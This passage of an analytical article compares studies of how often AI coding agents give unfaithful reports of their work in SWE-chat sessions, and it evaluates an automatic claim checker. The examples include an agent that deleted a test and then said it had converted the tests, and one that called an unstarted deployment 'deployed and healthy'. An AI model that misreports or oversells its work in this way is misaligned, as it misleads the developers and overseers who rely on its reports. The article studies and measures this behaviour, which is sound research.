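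Neither case resembles the agent that deleted a test, noted the deletion in its reasoning and then reported that it had converted the tests. All three would count as unfaithful, because the definition depends on the records of the work and not on what the agent knew. The 37% is therefore not the share of reports that contain a lie, or exactly the share that contain a falsehood, since a claim that goes beyond the records may be true.

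### How 1.8% and 37% can both be right

Yang and colleagues' rate is about 20 times Zhang's, although both come from SWE-chat. The difference in unit cannot explain the gap. A session can contain several reports, so the rate per session should have been higher than the rate per report if both studies had applied the same standard.

The explanation must therefore lie in what each study counted and how well it found it. Consider 1,000 sessions with one report each:

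- At a rate of 37.24%, 372 of the reports contain an unfaithful claim of some kind.
- Some of these claims are not overselling, such as a wrong explanation of a bug. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. If the same proportion of the 372 reports did so, 258 would oversell.
- At Zhang's rate of 1.8%, 18 sessions contain severe overselling.

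Both rates are then correct if about one in 14 overselling sessions is severe. Nobody has measured this proportion directly. If the judge caught only half of the severe cases, the proportion would be one in seven.

A proportion of this size is plausible, given how minor many unfaithful claims are. The agent that reported 14 pending to-do files when there were ten was wrong, but the error was neither flagrant nor consequential. Another agent pushed a fix and described the production system as "deployed and healthy" when the health check that passed was for an older version and the new one had not started. This error could be harmless if someone checked the system a minute later, but severe if someone relied on the claim during an outage.

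The 37% rate is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to verify an agent's reports, because even a minor false claim can mislead the next person or agent to work on the code. A company estimating how often a false report will cause serious trouble would do better to start from the 1.8% rate, or from the 0.1% rate if it works more like Transluce.

### What users' objections miss

The SWE-chat studies also allow a rough estimate of how many false reports go unchallenged. To collect their 339 challenged claims, Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 episodes in which Tang and colleagues had found a false status report, apparently all those from SWE-chat. Even if every episode came from a different session, they would cover only 21% of the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues studied.

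The random sample gives a higher figure. Of its 500 sessions, 162 (32%) had an unfaithful claim in the one report examined. This is a minimum, because it counts sessions without an eligible report as having no unfaithful claims. If at least 32% of sessions contain such a claim and users object in at most 21%, then users don't object in at least a third of the affected sessions.

| Share of SWE-chat sessions with a false or unsupported report | Estimate | Why the true share may differ |
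|---|---|---|
| Users objected | At most 21% | Lower, because one session can contain several objections; higher, because GPT-5.4 missed some |
| Random sampling found one | At least 32% | Higher, because nobody checked the session's other reports |

The comparison is rough, because sampling error alone could lower the result from a third to a quarter, and Yang and colleagues count some overstatements that a user might notice but not think worth mentioning. Still, these developers are willing to complain. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users interrupted the agent or pushed back after about half of their prompts. People who supervise less closely would probably miss more.

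Most of the 339 claims that users challenged were claims of success that the user could test, for example by restarting a server and seeing the same error again. Only 13, or 3.8%, were about whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. Such claims may be rare, or users may seldom notice them. Knowing the types of claim in the random sample would help settle this, but the researchers' breakdown by type covers only the challenged claims.

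For that breakdown, Yang and colleagues narrowed the 1,221 episodes further, to 297 cases. They included a case only if the agent admitted or corrected the claim after the user challenged it, and if they could match the claim to the original session. The 297 cases therefore exclude any in which the agent stood by a false claim.

When users object, correcting the problem takes some effort. In the 286 cases where the researchers could trace what followed, users sent an average of 4.3 further messages and the agent worked for a median of 5.6 minutes, not counting the time users spent reading and replying. Of the users' messages, 40% expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions. Some of this was surely annoyance at software that still did not work rather than at the report itself.

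### Automatic checking of claims

Checking hundreds of reports by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker, FaithDetector. It divides a report into claims and compares each one with the records, guided by the types of unfaithful claims the researchers had found. GPT-6 Astra found many more unfaithful claims with this procedure than with only a one-line request. In both cases, the model had no information about what happened after the report.

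The evaluation covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The published precision and recall figures are detailed enough to recover the number of claims in each group:

| | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims flagged | 42 | 78 |
| Faithful claims not flagged | 1,830 | 1,794 |
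| Precision | 91% | 79% |
| Recall | 87% | 60% |

The annotators judged 484 of the 2,356 claims unfaithful, or about 21%. Reports averaged almost six claims each, so if errors were independent, nearly three quarters of reports would contain at least one unfaithful claim. The actual share was 37%, which means that unfaithful claims cluster in the same reports. Reports with three or more unfaithful claims make up only 13% of the sample but must contain at least two thirds of all unfaithful claims.

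In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch and the simpler version did not. In another report, an agent said that an installation command had created a file that such commands normally create. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, but the annotators had accepted it as a reasonable inference. Whether to count such unchecked claims as misrepresentation is a matter of judgement, and a stricter rule would have produced a rate above 37%.

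Counting the reports that FaithDetector flags would also overstate the rate per report. It wrongly flags 2.2% of faithful claims, and a report with six faithful claims has six chances of a false alarm. If these errors are independent, about 13% of entirely faithful reports of that length would be flagged at least once. In a sample like this one, those false alarms would add about eight percentage points to the share of reports flagged.

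The scores may also be somewhat too high. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations could share errors with the detector, so both would miss the same claims. They tested the detector only on SWE-chat and recommend using it to support human reviewers instead of replacing them.

### Why these sessions cannot rank models

The real sessions in these two studies are a poor basis for judging which company's agent reports its work most honestly. Tang and colleagues did not compare agents by company, because SpecStory's files do not record the model and Claude models produced 94.9% of the annotated responses in their SWE-chat data. Zhang broke her results down by model but warns that comparisons between models are unreliable, since each model worked on a different, non-random subset of the sessions.

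Users choose which model to give a task to, and this can make equally honest models appear to differ in honesty. Suppose two models each give a false report in 10% of easy sessions and 50% of hard ones. If 80% of the first model's sessions are hard, compared with 20% of the second's, their overall rates of false reports are 42% and 18%. A stronger model could therefore look less honest only because people give it harder tasks.

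Researchers could in principle compare only sessions of similar difficulty, but difficulty is hard to judge from a session log. A session may be long because the task was hard or because the agent handled an easy task badly. People also used the models at different times and in different repositories, and one repository supplies about a sixth of SWE-chat. Small samples also make comparisons imprecise. If 30 of the 435 reports that Yang and colleagues examined came from a particular model, that model's rate would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

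Comparisons between the studies are also unreliable, because the studies measured different things. OpenAI's rate of less than 1% is the share of its internal agents' traffic that a monitor flagged for deception. The 37% for SWE-chat is the share of reports, most of them probably from Claude, in which people checking line by line found at least one unsupported claim. If someone checked OpenAI's sessions in the same way, the rate could be many times higher.

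A fair comparison would give every model the same tasks. OpenAI does this for its own models by replaying Codex sessions, and outsiders could use SWE-chat to do something similar. Baumann and colleagues point to SWE-Together, a benchmark that turns SWE-chat sessions into tasks that any agent can carry out with a simulated user. The simulated user would have to object about as often as a real one does, because an agent may report its work differently to someone who checks it.
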